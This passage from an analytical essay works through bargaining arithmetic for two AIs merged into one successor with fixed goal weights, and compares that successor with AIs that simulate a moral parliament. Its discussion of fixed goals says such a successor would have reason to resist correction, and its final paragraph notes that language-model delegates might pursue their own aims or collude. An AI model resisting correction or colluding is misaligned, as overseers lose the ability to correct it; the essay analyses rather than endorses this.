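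Their results also cover training that gives more weight to a benevolent persona while keeping the model's overall behaviour close to what it was. If the components on that persona's side lose no weight and the change in behaviour is small enough, some opposed component must gain weight. The weights of the delegates in the imagined parliament can therefore change a good deal while the model acts much as before, so steady behaviour is poor evidence that those weights are fixed.

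### An unforeseen discovery

A change in circumstances can show whether a merged AI is still bargaining between its parents' goals. When the two AIs divided one unit of computing time, with utilities of √x and √(1 − x) and bargaining powers of 3 to 1, theorem-proving got three quarters of the time and the weights were √3 to 1. Suppose the theorem-proving AI's utility is the square root of the number of theorems proved, and after the merger someone finds an unforeseen method that proves four times as many in the same time. The theorem-proving AI's utility from a given amount of time then doubles, from √x to √(4x) = 2√x.

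The successor's weights stay the same, so it now maximises

√3 × 2√x + √(1 − x)

As more time goes to theorems, the first term rises at a rate of √3/√x and the second falls at a rate of 1/(2√(1 − x)). These rates are equal when x = 12(1 − x), so theorems get 12/13 of the time.

A parliament that bargained again with the same powers would maximise (2√x)³ × √(1 − x). Doubling the utility multiplies every option's score by eight, so the parliament would still give theorems three quarters of the time.

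| Situation | Time for theorems | Theorem-proving AI's utility | Forecasting AI's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| After it, with the fixed function | 0.92 | 1.92 | 0.28 |
| After it, with a fresh bargain | 0.75 | 1.73 | 0.50 |

The discovery isn't just a change of units, which the parents would have cancelled out by halving the theorem-proving AI's weight.

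The example shows that "a fixed moral parliament" can mean one with fixed weights or one with fixed seats. If the weights are fixed, the successor fits the description, but its delegates are only terms in a sum. If the seats are fixed and the delegates keep bargaining, the successor doesn't fit, because a parliament with 75 seats for theorems and 25 for forecasts would have left the forecasts with a quarter of the time. Bostrom had bargaining delegates in mind, as did Newberry and Ord. In their sense, a merged AI with a fixed utility function has no parliament, and "one agent with a compromise goal" describes it better.

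Insisting on fresh bargaining would have been a mistake for the forecasting AI if the parents had foreseen the discovery. Suppose they had given it an even chance of happening. A single Nash bargain would then give theorems about 0.59 of the successor's time without the discovery and 0.85 with it. The theorem-proving AI would expect a utility of 1.304 and the forecasting AI 0.516. If they had instead agreed to bargain again once they knew whether the discovery had happened, theorems would get 0.75 of the time either way, and the AIs would expect only 1.299 and 0.500. Both do slightly better with fixed weights, because the successor spends more time on theorems when they are easier to prove, and the forecasting AI gets extra time when they are not.

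The forecasting AI loses out in the original example only because nobody foresaw the discovery, so it received nothing in return for the risk. Parents worried about surprises could guarantee each goal a minimum share of the time, but this would sometimes stop the successor from using the machines where they do the most good.

### Can a goal secede?

After the discovery, no part of the successor has a reason to leave. The successor judges outcomes by the weighted sum, which has risen from 2 to 3.6. That sum already includes the fall in the forecasting AI's utility from 0.50 to 0.28, and no separate agent exists to resent the loss.

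Under a treaty, the forecasting AI would still exist and could compare 0.28 with what it would get by leaving. It would do better to leave if it could take more than a thirteenth of the computing time with it. The parties would therefore have to enforce the treaty for as long as it lasted. Dai wanted merging to remove this kind of continuing burden.

The successor might still divide itself into a theorem-proving AI and a forecasting AI if that raised the weighted sum. But if it had done so before the discovery and permanently given the theorem-proving AI three quarters of the time, the sum would have risen to only 3.5, because the theorem-proving AI could not have used any of the forecasting AI's time. A successor that expects to learn useful things therefore has a reason not to divide itself.

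Copying the successor wouldn't bring its parents back either. Parfit describes someone torn between duty and desire who is about to divide into two people. He can't escape the dilemma by planning for one to do his duty and the other to follow his desire, because the one meant to do his duty would be just as torn as he was. Each copy of the successor would likewise pursue both parents' goals with the same weights, so someone would have to rebuild the parents to recover them.

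The parents' goals also stay fixed after the merger. Dai allowed that some of an AI's goals, such as answering philosophical questions, might not involve maximising anything, and he supposed that the AI could satisfy these before it treated the rest as something to maximise. The order matters a great deal because an AI that agrees to merge before it has finished thinking about what it wants could commit its successor to a goal that it would later have rejected. The successor would have a reason to resist any correction, since a version of itself with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones.

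The parents could write a review into the contract, so that the successor would have to reconsider its goals after a set time or if it found certain arguments convincing. But they would have to decide in advance who carries out the review and what counts as a good argument. If the review were just another round of bargaining, they would also lose some of the benefit of fixed weights.

### AIs that simulate a parliament

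Designers could also build an AI that contains a working parliament from the start. In an early proposal from 2023, a powerful AI would simulate a moral parliament and follow its decisions. This was meant to stop the AI from taking one ethical theory to an extreme or making the moral mistakes of its time permanent.

The proposal includes an example with 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism, 30 per cent in Kant's duty-based ethics and 30 per cent in virtue ethics, which is about good character. The utilitarian delegates might want to replace humanity, perhaps with digital minds that use resources more efficiently, and the Kantian delegates would strongly oppose this. In the example, though, the Kantians care only that nobody kills people, not how well off people are, so the two groups can agree to keep humans alive and make their lives as good as possible.

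This deal doesn't show that the AI needs a parliament, because a fixed weighted sum could recommend the same policy if it gave the Kantian objection enough weight. A parliament is more useful when opinions change, because its seats can be reallocated in response to new arguments, while a merger's weights stay fixed. Fixing the seats at 40, 30 and 30 forever would remove this advantage, and the AI would preserve today's opinions about moral theories instead of today's moral rules.

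The designers of such an AI also know which delegates it has, because they put them there, so nobody has to infer the seats from its behaviour. The example of the two pairs shows that this inference is impossible for a fixed sum. After the discovery about theorems, a simulated parliament whose delegates used the Nash rule would keep to its three-quarters split. It would also have a parliament's weaknesses, including possible cycles and the efficiency lost by bargaining afresh.

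Whether such an AI is one agent depends on how the delegates work. If they are simple formulas inside a program that always reaches a decision, Korsgaard's comparison with a state fits well. If they are capable language models, like the delegates that Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose, they might pursue aims of their own or collude. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* suggests that its framework could help assess whether interacting models have become a collective agent, and what goal that agent appears to pursue. It would be worrying to find that a simulated parliament pursues a goal that none of its moral theories supports, because the list of seats would no longer explain what the AI does.
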